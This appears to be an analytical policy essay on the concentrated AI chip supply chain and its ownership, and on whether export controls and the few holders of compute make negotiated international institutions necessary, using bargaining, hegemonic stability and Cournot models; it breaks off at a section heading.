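# AI Compute and International Institutions: Does Control by a Few Make Negotiated Governance Necessary?

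## What AI compute is, who controls it, and what is being asked

Artificial intelligence (AI) compute, usually shortened to compute, is the processing power of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Very few firms can make these chips. One company in Taiwan produces nearly all of the leading ones, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build. Most of the finished chips end up in the United States. Since October 2022 the US government has limited their sale to China through export controls, which are rules that forbid or require a licence for the sale of goods or technology abroad. It has both tightened and loosened these controls since then.

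Writers on AI policy often compare compute with oil. In *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, the think tank IAPS argues that both are scarce, concentrated, controllable and valuable to economies and armies. But oil lies under many countries, and its owners and buyers formed negotiated institutions, meaning treaties, organisations or standing agreements whose rules the members have bargained over and accepted. Exporting states coordinate output through OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, and industrial importers agreed in the 1970s to share emergency stocks through the International Energy Agency. Compute is made in factories, and far fewer parties control it. The question is whether it will also come under negotiated institutions, and whether it needs to.

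### What compute does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. To train one, a developer repeatedly runs data through it, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes arithmetic, because every chatbot answer requires many passes through those numbers. Most of this work is multiplication and addition that can be done in parallel, so chips that do many calculations at once are much faster than an ordinary processor.

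OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist and where they go. A shortage therefore limits both the models a developer can build and the number of people it can serve.

Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 33% to longer training runs and 27% to better chips. So a developer with inferior chips can make up some of the gap by using more of them or training for longer, though this takes more money and electricity.

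Some analysts doubt that compute matters this much. In 2025 John Villasenor argued for the Brookings Institution that American controls had pushed Chinese firms to invent more efficient ways of training. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, at roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that developers who find a more efficient method use it to train bigger models and serve more customers, while still buying chips. Spending data support this. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Efficient methods also spread more easily than hardware, because once a firm publishes one, rivals with more chips can use it too.

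Chips differ in computing power, so Epoch AI counts them in units equal to one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that sold for about $34,000. A newer Google chip, the TPUv7, can perform about 2.3 times as many operations a second, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out memory and software, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out, and can overstate the capacity of chips that are slower in practice than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these were running by then, because installation takes time.

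### One chip's route to a data centre

Nvidia, an American company, designs high-end AI chips such as the Blackwell family but does not build them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's designs made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide at the end of 2025. Google came second with its TPU chips, which go mainly into its own data centres, and Amazon and AMD, also American, had smaller shares. China's Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025. Nvidia's lead could be challenged. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPUs double in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents in July to September 2026.

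To make a chip from a design, a factory has to print features smaller than a virus. This requires an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which projects the pattern onto a silicon wafer using light of very short wavelength. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes these machines. This stage of production is a chokepoint, meaning that one or a few suppliers control it and others cannot soon replace them.

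Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC earned 72.5% of all contract chipmaking revenue in April to June 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Those figures include chips for phones, televisions and many other products, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production.

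That hold is incomplete. Samsung has won orders for some AI accelerators, including Nvidia's Groq 3, according to Zeng (2026) of the market researcher IDC. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that Intel and Samsung also brought the newest generation of chips, called "2-nanometre", to market in early 2026, before TSMC did. TSMC followed within months, and by the third quarter the new generation accounted for 8% of its wafer revenue, Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reported. The ability to produce in bulk seems to have mattered more than being first.

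Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Building plants abroad does not transfer control of them. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, summarising Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reports that TSMC's American expansion began operating in 2025, but the technology and know-how remain with the Taiwanese company.

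The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacks of fast memory chips placed beside the processor, is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and three companies make most of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives their revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK hynix and 33% for Samsung, both South Korean, and 18% for the American firm Micron (the shares sum to more than 100% because of rounding). SK hynix had 64% a year earlier and may since have lost first place. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter revenue from this memory at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. China's CXMT had 9% of the wider market for working memory (DRAM) in that quarter, according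 to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), but Counterpoint lists no Chinese supplier of high-bandwidth memory.

The memory then goes to TSMC, which mounts it with the processor in a single package. Epoch AI considers this step, advanced packaging, one of the main bottlenecks in AI chip production, along with advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC essentially controls packaging capacity as well. Taiwanese firms such as ASE, along with American ones, do assembly and testing.

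AI chips end up in data centres, where thousands work together, each drawing around 1,000 watts. The AI Index counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. These counts are a poor guide to computing capacity, though, because sites vary enormously in size. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

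No country has the whole supply chain for AI compute. The United States leads in design and data centres, Taiwan in fabrication and packaging, and South Korea in memory, while the Netherlands has the lithography machines. Economists call such goods complements because each is useful only with the others, whereas one country's oil can replace another's. The chain can grow only as fast as its slowest link, and a break at any link stops the rest. Huawei has had to build its chips through a separate chain since US controls restricted its access to TSMC, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

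### Making, owning and using

Control of AI compute is divided among makers, owners and users. The makers, from ASML to Nvidia, decide who gets new chips. Owners decide how existing chips are used and who may rent them. Users, who often rent the chips, decide which models to train.

Ownership is about as concentrated as manufacturing. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

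Some of the largest users of AI compute own very little of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rent most of their hardware from cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Yet OpenAI may have used more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceX's. These estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. Together, the five probably used less than half of the compute then in operation. Much of the rest went to smaller AI developers and to tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

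AI developers can also rent compute from their competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, another developer that is now part of SpaceX.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, using customs records and domestic production figures, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share appears to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data, puts it at 60% to 63% a year for 2022 to 2024 and 78% for the first half of 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent machines from abroad, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it.

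China's share depends on whether one counts smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese companies rent overseas. Epoch AI leaves out both and estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. ChinaTalk tried to include both. Two of its writers, working separately and with different methods, each estimated roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though they were confident in that figure only to within an order of magnitude. That would be about 14% of a world total of 20 million, although the two figures may be from slightly different dates. The five American companies hold several times as much even on the highest of these estimates.

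Over time, the ability to make chips matters more than owning them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. Developers also stop using older chips for the most demanding work. The median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model that a developer trained on it was 3.9 years. Chips, unlike oil, are not used up, but a country that stops receiving them still falls behind, as China's declining share of ownership suggests.

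Governments mostly do not make, own or use AI compute themselves. The US government has legal power over it: it can forbid Nvidia to sell chips, and with its allies' help it can keep ASML's best machines out of China. A *holder* is any state or firm that controls a chokepoint or a large stock of compute, so Nvidia and the United States are both holders. Their interests may differ, since Nvidia earns money from sales that the US government may want to stop. A state that controls no chokepoint and has little compute is a *non-holder*, and most countries are non-holders.

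### Rivalry and excludability

Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others, and *excludable* if its owner can keep others out. A loaf of bread is both, while an unscrambled radio broadcast is neither, because one more listener takes nothing from the rest and nobody can stop people from tuning in.

While a chip is training one firm's model, nobody else can use it, and there are currently too few chips to meet demand. TSMC's most heavily used advanced production lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, and TSMC's management said in October that demand for AI chips still far exceeded supply. UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026* reports that SK hynix has promised at least half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 to 14 large customers, so later buyers will have to compete for the rest.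 The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI says the most likely cause is that Anthropic and OpenAI were both buying all the compute they could.

Keeping others from using AI compute is also fairly easy. The chips are kept in locked, guarded buildings. A manufacturer can decline an order, a cloud company can close an account, and a government can refuse an export licence.

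Compute is excludable. Google can keep others from using its chips, so compute is shared only when someone decides to share it. Fish in the open sea are rival, since each boat's catch leaves fewer for the rest, but no boat can keep the others away. Oil can be in the same condition underground. Where several owners have land above one reservoir, each well draws oil from beneath the neighbours' land, and everyone has a reason to pump quickly before the others do. Fishers and well owners share the resource whether they like it or not, and they must either agree on limits or watch the stock run down. Once oil is in a barrel, its owner can keep others from using it, so oil resembles compute at some stages of the business but not at others.

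Exclusion is incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute, which is a serious failure if the aim is to hold China back. But it is only about 3% of the world total, so it barely changes who the main holders are. Renting compute from abroad is harder to trace, and ChinaTalk cites it as one of the two main reasons its own count is so uncertain.

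Trained models and the harms they cause can spread beyond whoever controls the compute. A trained model is a file, and once its developer publishes it, anyone can copy it without leaving less for others. If a model helps somebody carry out a cyberattack, the damage may reach countries other than the one that trained it. Some arguments for international institutions start from this possibility that the consequences of using chips will be shared even if the chips are not.

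### What "necessary" can mean

The claim that compute makes negotiated institutions necessary could be a prediction that events will push those who control compute into institutions whether or not they want them, much as a shrinking catch pushes fishers towards quotas. The natural way to test this is to look at who held comparable inputs in the past, whether they ended up bargaining, and if so, what forced them to.

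Or it could be a claim about the holders' own aims. They may want things that none of them can get alone, such as an assurance that a rival will not cut corners on safety to get ahead. They would then need an agreement, but they might not reach one. Two states can fail to make a deal that would benefit both because neither trusts the other to comply. Much therefore depends on verification, which means checking that the parties do what they agreed.

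The claim could also be about what everyone could accept. Even if the holders of compute can manage well alone, a country without it might object that others write the rules on which its economy and safety depend, and might hold that no arrangement is acceptable unless it has a say. Evidence about how the holders will behave cannot settle this version of the claim, which requires an argument about fairness and some reason to think that a lesser remedy, such as a promise of steady supply, would not be enough.

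One of these claims can be true while another is false. If the United States licensed chips to every country on generous terms, it might feel no pressure to negotiate and have no use for a treaty, while the buyers thought a treaty essential because Washington could revoke a licence at any time. Or the United States and China might badly need an agreement for their own security and sign one that gave other states no voice. The comparison with oil makes it easy to mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for another. OPEC's existence is evidence of what oil exporters did under pressure. It is much weaker evidence that exporters of some other good would need such a body, and almost no evidence about whether poor importing countries got terms they could accept.

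Excludability bears most directly on the prediction because it removes the pressure that pushes fishers to negotiate. An owner who can shut everyone else out seems not to need their consent, and the view that a few holders never have to negotiate starts from this idea.

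## The view that a few holders never have to negotiate

Julian Gretzinger, in *The Compute Bloc*, a speculative essay of July 2026, reaches this view by way of oil. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Geology scattered oil across the Middle East, the Americas, Africa, Russia and the North Sea, so many states own some.
2. No owner could dictate terms to the rest. The alternative to endless conflict was to bargain, and cartels, treaties and institutions came out of the bargaining.
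3. Compute is manufactured through a handful of chokepoints, so it has few holders.
4. Nobody can join the holders quickly. A leading-edge chip factory takes about a decade and tens of billions of dollars, plus knowledge that few organisations have.
5. So the pressure that brought oil's owners to the table is missing, and the holders of compute may never have to sit down with anyone.

The premise about oil may be historically wrong. Even if it is right, the conclusion also requires that the holders can refuse people access. Gretzinger's earlier essay, *The Chip, Not the Code*, gives the reason to think they can. Published models are easy to copy and run on fairly modest hardware, but training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of chips wired together in one place for months. Controlling the chips therefore gives the holders considerable influence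 over who trains the next frontier model, though little over models already in circulation.

Refusing a determined buyer seems to slow that buyer down without shutting them out entirely. Gretzinger writes, "You cannot smuggle a training run," but people do smuggle the chips for one, and Chinese companies can rent others abroad.

Gretzinger expects states to settle into four tiers. States in the top tier control chip design, leading-edge manufacturing or lithography, and they set the terms for everyone else. States in the second tier host a lot of compute but may depend on others for the chips. The third tier consists of allies that get a reliable supply as long as they stay on good terms with a holder. States in the bottom tier use AI as a service, with no capacity of their own and no assurance that the service will continue. Many governments now want "sovereign AI", meaning compute and models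 that need no other country's permission, but for most this will mean running models on imported chips. States with large markets have something to trade, but small states must align with a holder or fall behind.

Countries fit these tiers loosely. The Netherlands belongs at the top because of ASML, yet it hosts very little of the world's AI compute and cannot make a leading AI chip. The top tier has several members, and each depends on the others.

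Gretzinger fears two outcomes. One is capture, in which a single bloc gains lasting control of the chokepoints and sets terms for the world. The other is fragmentation, in which rival blocs build incompatible kinds of compute with no common standards. The essay describes both as ungoverned, but that seems wrong about capture. A bloc with that much control would make plenty of rules, and the objection would be that nobody else had agreed to them.

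### How fallbacks decide the terms

A little arithmetic shows why a lone supplier can set terms. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two parties dividing the value of a deal. Each gets its fallback, which is what it would have if the talks failed, plus half of whatever value remains. If the deal is worth V, the supplier's fallback is s and the buyer's is b, the supplier gets

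s + (V − s − b) / 2

and the buyer gets b plus the same half. This division maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. Nash showed that it is the only one to meet a short list of conditions, such as that parties in identical positions get identical shares.

Take a deal over chips that is worth 100 in all. The numbers are invented.

| | One supplier | Many suppliers |
|---|---|---|
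| Supplier's fallback | 60 | 10 |
| Buyer's fallback | 10 | 70 |
| Left to share | 30 | 20 |
| Supplier gets | 75 | 20 |
| Buyer gets | 25 | 80 |

A buyer who walks away from the only supplier has almost nothing to fall back on, perhaps some older chips, while the supplier can sell to the next customer. With many suppliers, the buyer can go elsewhere, and a supplier that loses the sale may be left with unsold stock. The chips are equally useful in both cases, but the change in fallbacks raises the supplier's share from 20 with many suppliers to 75 with only one.

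The supplier's fallback of 60 depends on a queue of buyers. If demand for chips fell, it would still be the only supplier, but its fallback might drop to 30, and the split would become 60 to 40. So some of compute holders' current power comes from the shortage. Their control of the chokepoints may last for a decade or more, as Gretzinger expects, but the shortage may end much sooner.

### Wanting the lead and expecting it to hold

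Gretzinger regards the holders' freedom to dictate as a danger. Others want one holder, the United States, to keep its lead and use it. That is a claim about what should happen, and it needs its own defence. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Chris McGuire starts from how narrow the lead is. He argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so the American lead rests on compute alone.

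By McGuire's figures, that foundation was getting stronger. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans implied that they would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei could not make up for this with volume. Even if it was making twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, the total computing power of the chips it produced would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for 2026 is close to that forecast.

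If the figures are right, the United States gains by waiting. Its lead grows each year without an agreement, whereas it cannot take back chips it has sold. McGuire estimated that exporting 3 million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Someone who expects AI to decide military power, and would rather the United States had that power than China, could also see a treaty that let China catch up as a loss, even if China fully complied with it.

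This is a strong argument against giving China chips for little in return, but a weaker argument that the United States can manage without agreements. McGuire attributes the weakness of Chinese chipmaking to American and allied controls on manufacturing equipment, so the lead depends partly on what other governments decide. McGuire was also protesting the Trump administration's recent approval of H200 sales to China, and thought China's refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. If so, China was bargaining despite its poor alternatives, and the United States was making concessions even though it could have done well without a deal.

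### Why a dominant state might want rules

Both bargains in the worked example end in a deal. The lone supplier does far better than one supplier among many, but it too gains by selling, since 75 is more than 60. Weak bargaining power therefore explains why a buyer gets bad terms, but not why the two sides would write down no rules, set up no body to settle disputes and make no promises about next year.

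A dominant supplier may even want to make such promises. Suppose a buyer must build data centres before it can use the chips, and fears that the supplier will then cut it off or raise the price. The buyer builds less, and the deal is worth 80 instead of 100. If the supplier's fallback is worth 60 and the buyer's 10, only 10 remains to be split evenly, so the supplier gets 65. An institution that made a promise of steady terms believable would bring the supplier back to 75 and also leave the buyer 10 better off. The supplier would have to weigh that gain against losing the freedom to change its mind, which this calculation leaves out and which a government might value highly.

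In the 1970s, some theorists went further and argued that international rules come from domination, a view known as hegemonic stability theory. *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (Keohane, 2016) uses "hegemon" to mean a state able to make and enforce the rules. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger had blamed the depth of the Great Depression on the lack of one. He argued that Britain could no longer steady the world economy and that the United States was unwilling to. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) quotes his claim that there had to be "one stabilizer". Such a country would buy goods that had no other market, lend abroad steadily and supply cash in a financial panic.

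Kindleberger treated stability as a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they pay for it. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, explains that an actor that is large compared with the rest of the group has more incentive to provide such a good itself and to organise others to help. To use invented numbers again, if rules cost 30 to set up and bring a benefit of 10 to each of ten countries, no country will pay for them alone. But if one country is big enough to gain 40, it can pay the whole cost and still come out ahead, and the others get the rules free.

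Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, applied the idea to trade. A large, advanced country gains income and growth from open trade. It also gains power, because it can threaten to stop trading, which would hurt its partners more than itself. While its lead is growing, it has both the motive and the means to create an open system. A few large countries at unequal levels of development are more likely to restrict trade, because openness would leave the less advanced ones exposed. This outcome looks a lot like Gretzinger's fragmentation, and it suggests that two or three big holders could be worse for common rules than one.

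These theorists expected rules to emerge where power is concentrated, while Gretzinger expects none. To support the claim that governance arises among many holders, the essay cites a 1983 book that Krasner edited, but Krasner's own article leans toward the opposite view.

A hegemon can still negotiate the rules it supplies. In *The Political Economy of International Relations*, Gilpin (1987) cites the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and the International Monetary Fund, which the United States and its allies set up after the Second World War. The United States led, but the members bargained over the terms and accepted them. Gilpin thought that a hegemon needs this acceptance, and that its system weakens once others see it as self-serving.

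However, Gilpin's argument holds only if the dominant state believes in open markets and the other major powers have an interest in them. Without that belief, dominance is more likely to lead to an imperial system that restricts its weaker members, as the Soviet bloc did. Gilpin found the right conditions only twice, in the century of British leadership before 1914 and in the American-led order after 1945. He also made the hegemon responsible for preventing states with monopoly power from exploiting others. In compute, the likeliest hegemon, the United States, is itself one of the monopolists, and there is no higher authority to restrain it.

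The historical evidence for the theory is thin. Only three of the six periods that Krasner examined support it. Stone and colleagues point out that countries were turning to bilateral trade deals at the height of British power, and that the United States did the same in the 1930s, when it had recently become the dominant industrial economy.

Keohane (1984) argued in *After Hegemony* that a hegemon can help create institutions but isn't necessary, because countries can create them without one if they share important enough interests. Institutions are also easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlast the power that built them. This gives a holder that expects to decline a reason to bargain early, while it can still shape the rules. Gretzinger's holders lack that reason only if their position is as durable as the essay assumes.

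Snidal (1985) makes the most important objection for compute in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*. Snidal distinguished a benevolent version of the theory, in which the hegemon bears the cost of rules that benefit everyone, from a coercive one, in which it makes others pay. Both versions assume that the good at stake is public and that states cannot act together without a leader. Where those assumptions fail, a hegemon's decline may even improve outcomes. Access to chips is not a public good, because it is rival and excludable. Hegemonic stability theory therefore gives no direct reason to expect the United States to supply rules for sharing compute.

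### When shutting others out is cheap

Stone and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a dominant state can choose whether to shut others out. In each round, the dominant state proposes which countries should join a joint effort and what they should contribute, and those countries decide whether to comply. If countries benefit whether or not they contribute, the dominant state can punish those that don't only by suspending the effort, which also hurts itself. The larger the dominant state is, the less credible this threat is, and the fewer countries contribute.

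The leader can instead pay a fixed cost to exclude non-contributors. Every country then contributes, because it gets nothing otherwise, and the leader picks the level of effort, a, that makes

(W + w)aᵇ − aᶜ − m

as large as possible. Here w is the leader's size, W is the combined size of the other countries, b and c set how fast benefits and costs rise with effort, and m is the cost of exclusion. If m is low enough, the leader always prefers to exclude. For any given m, there is also a size above which a leader will do so. Where exclusion is impractical, large leaders build institutions, which help them to catch shirkers sooner. Some leaders of middling size would exclude if they had no other option but will pay for an institution if they can have one. The very largest exclude anyway.

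This is better support for Gretzinger's forecast than the comparison with oil. The United States is large and can easily keep others from its chips, so it would have no use for an institution that shared them out. But this explanation depends on how easily others can be excluded more than on how few holders there are. Global communications followed a similar pattern. Stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so no state could settle the use of the radio spectrum alone, and states agreed on rules for allocating it. But a country with satellites can photograph others without their consent, and by the early 1990s no comparable rules had emerged for that.

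Excluding other countries has drawbacks beyond the work of enforcement. After 1945 the United States could have exploited its position one country at a time. Stone and colleagues think it built open institutions instead because it needed prosperous allies against the Soviet Union, and discrimination would have done too much harm to its security. Today, shutting a country out of the chip market loses the seller a sale and gives that country a reason to buy from China or build its own supply.

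Both of those drawbacks look small at present. Chipmakers have more orders than they can fill, and in December 2025 McGuire found no evidence of any Chinese-owned data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. If Huawei began exporting AI chips in quantity, those excluded could buy from it instead, and Washington might start to see the appeal of rules that kept customers on its side.

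Wood (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* that chokepoints often become places of negotiation and institution-building. Wood's examples are mostly canals, ports and border regions, where neighbours share a site and many of them depend on the traffic for income. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz hurt Gulf oil producers as well as their customers. A chip supplier with a full order book loses much less by turning a customer away.

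This reasoning about exclusion does not apply to the harm that AI may do. The United States can refuse to sell chips to China, but it cannot keep out the effects of what China does with the compute it already has. Protection against a dangerous model is closer to a public good, and for public goods Stone and colleagues predict that larger leaders will be more willing to pay for institutions. A few holders could therefore ration chips as they pleased and still need one another's agreement about how to use them. Threats would be a poor substitute for that agreement. The United States could hardly threaten to leave its own models unguarded against misuse until China guarded its models, since Americans would be among the first to suffer.

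## The view that the holders need an agreement among themselves

Gretzinger's argument is about the holders' power over everyone else. The holders have less power over one another, because no country controls the whole supply chain. The United States can refuse to sell Nvidia's chips but cannot make them alone. On this view, even the strongest holder has to bargain, but only with a handful of others, and most countries would have no part in the talks.

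The US government accepts the premise, at least in public. The State Department said in November 2026 that "no nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone" (reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's name for AI since President Trump signed an executive order to rename it. The statement is weak evidence for the premise, because governments like to flatter their allies. The supply chain is better evidence, because its structure gives every holder a reason to want the others' cooperation.

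### Why a small group might manage it

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave a reason to expect a group as small as the holders to succeed. Members of a group often have a common aim, but each would rather leave the work to the others. Suppose a contribution costs one member $10 and produces $30 in benefits, which the group shares equally. In a group of two, the contributor gets back $15, so it will contribute without any prompting. In a group of thirty, it gets back $1, so it won't.

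Members of a small group can also see who has failed to contribute, and they have fewer deals to make. The most important suppliers of AI chips are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, which provides chipmaking equipment and materials. Five parties form ten pairs, compared with nearly 18,000 for the world's 190 or so states.

Bargaining is simpler among a few sellers, but Olson saw that each one also has more power to spoil the deal. A cartel usually needs every important seller, because one that stays out can sell as much as it likes at the high price the others maintain. The last seller to join can therefore demand a lot in return for signing.

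### Oil sellers and chip suppliers in Cournot's models

How much the holders would gain from an agreement, and at whose expense, depends on whether they sell substitutes or complements. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot modelled both cases in 1838. He used water from two mineral springs as his example of substitutes, and copper and zinc, which a brass maker has to buy together, as his example of complements.

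Suppose that buyers take 12 − P units when the price is P, and that production costs nothing. Two oil producers each decide how much to sell. If they sell q₁ and q₂, the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂ and the first producer earns

q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂)

The first producer earns the most when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. The second producer reasons in the same way, and both conditions hold only when each sells 4 units. Together they sell 8 units at a price of 4. As a cartel, they would sell 6 units at a price of 6.

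Suppose instead that the two sellers supply things that are useless apart, such as a chip design and the work of the factory that makes the chip. Each sets its own price, and the buyer cares only about the total. The designer earns p₁(12 − p₁ − p₂). This is the same expression as before, with prices in place of quantities, so each charges 4. The buyer pays 8, and only 4 units sell. Each supplier raises its price without counting the sales the other loses as a result. If they chose a price together, they would charge 6 in total and sell 6 units.

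| | Total price | Quantity | Joint profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two oil producers, separately | 4 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Two oil producers, as a cartel | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 |
| Designer and factory, separately | 8 | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| Designer and factory, together | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 |

The buyers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. An agreement raises the sellers' joint profit from 32 to 36 in both cases. The oil cartel does this at its customers' expense, but the chip suppliers' agreement also benefits customers. An agreement among the holders of compute would therefore not have to harm customers as the oil cartel does, even if its members wanted only to make money.

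The gain is larger when the chain has more stages. If four suppliers of complementary parts set their prices separately, each charges 2.4, the buyer pays 9.6 and only 2.4 units sell. Their combined profit is about 23, compared with the 36 they could earn by setting prices together.

Every partner is still tempted to cheat. Under an equal split, each oil producer in the cartel sells 3 units and earns 18. If one sells 4.5 units instead, the price falls to 4.5, and that producer earns 20.25 while its partner earns only 13.5. The profits are the same for chips, but there a firm cheats by raising its price. A factory that agreed to charge 3 can raise its price to 4.5 and earn 20.25, while the designer's profit falls to 13.5 and the buyer pays 7.5 instead of 6.

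Fear of retaliation may keep the partners from cheating. A partner that cheats for one period gains 2.25. If the agreement then collapses and both return to acting separately, the cheat loses 2 in every later period, which more than cancels the gain after two periods. Patient partners who can see each other's behaviour may therefore not need a court or a treaty to enforce their agreement.

The model also assumes that suppliers can make as many units as buyers will take, which isn't currently true of AI chips. If the factories could make only 4 units, the price would be 8 whether the suppliers set it separately or together, so an agreement on prices would gain them nothing. They could still gain by expanding every stage together, but firms have arranged some of this by contract. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought about 23% of ASML between them and helped to pay for the development of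 its next machines. So coordination does bring economic gains, but they are a weak argument for an agreement between governments.

### What it takes to refuse a buyer

Cournot's sellers want to sell, but governments sometimes want to refuse a buyer they think is dangerous, and then a fall in sales is the purpose of the agreement. A buyer needs at least one willing supplier at every stage of the supply chain, so the holders can shut it out at a single stage if every supplier capable of doing that stage's work refuses to sell.

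The Dutch government alone could keep the most advanced lithography machines from China, because ASML is their only maker. It has barred ASML from selling them there since 2019, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The United States still had to ask the Dutch to act. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, published by the American opinion newsletter Amuse on X, a machine bound for a Chinese customer contained too little American technology for the United States to block its sale, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. Dutch officials saw an American intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and the machine was not shipped.

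Other chipmaking machines come from several countries. Applied Materials, an American company, competes with Tokyo Electron of Japan. ASML and Japan's Nikon both make the older kind of lithography machine, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it risked sending its own firms' orders to foreign competitors. The Netherlands and Japan brought in matching rules only in 2023, although the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the American controls as coordinated with them. The Dutch rules covered ASML's best DUV machines. In 2024 the Dutch government tightened them and took over the licensing of two older models, which the United States had been handling.

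The three governments managed this through parallel national rules, without a treaty or a joint body, which fits Olson's expectation about small groups. But the rules left a large gap, because most DUV machines remained legal to sell. The Hindustan Times reports that Chinese buyers accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of them to make Huawei's AI processors, though industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, half the usual rate.

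Nobody cheated by making those sales, but they give an idea of the temptation to cheat. If the Netherlands stops ASML's sales to China, all the allies share whatever security this brings, while ASML bears most of the loss. China provided 19% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. The toolmakers also spend some of that money on the research that keeps them ahead of Chinese competitors, so even a government that wants to hold China back has a respectable reason to let some sales continue.

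Meanwhile, suppliers that will never join an agreement are growing. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers had less than a tenth of their home market in 2021 and have more than a quarter now. The allies can still cut off supply at the stages where those firms cannot compete, but an agreement covers less of the market each time a Chinese firm catches up.

### A deadline for allies

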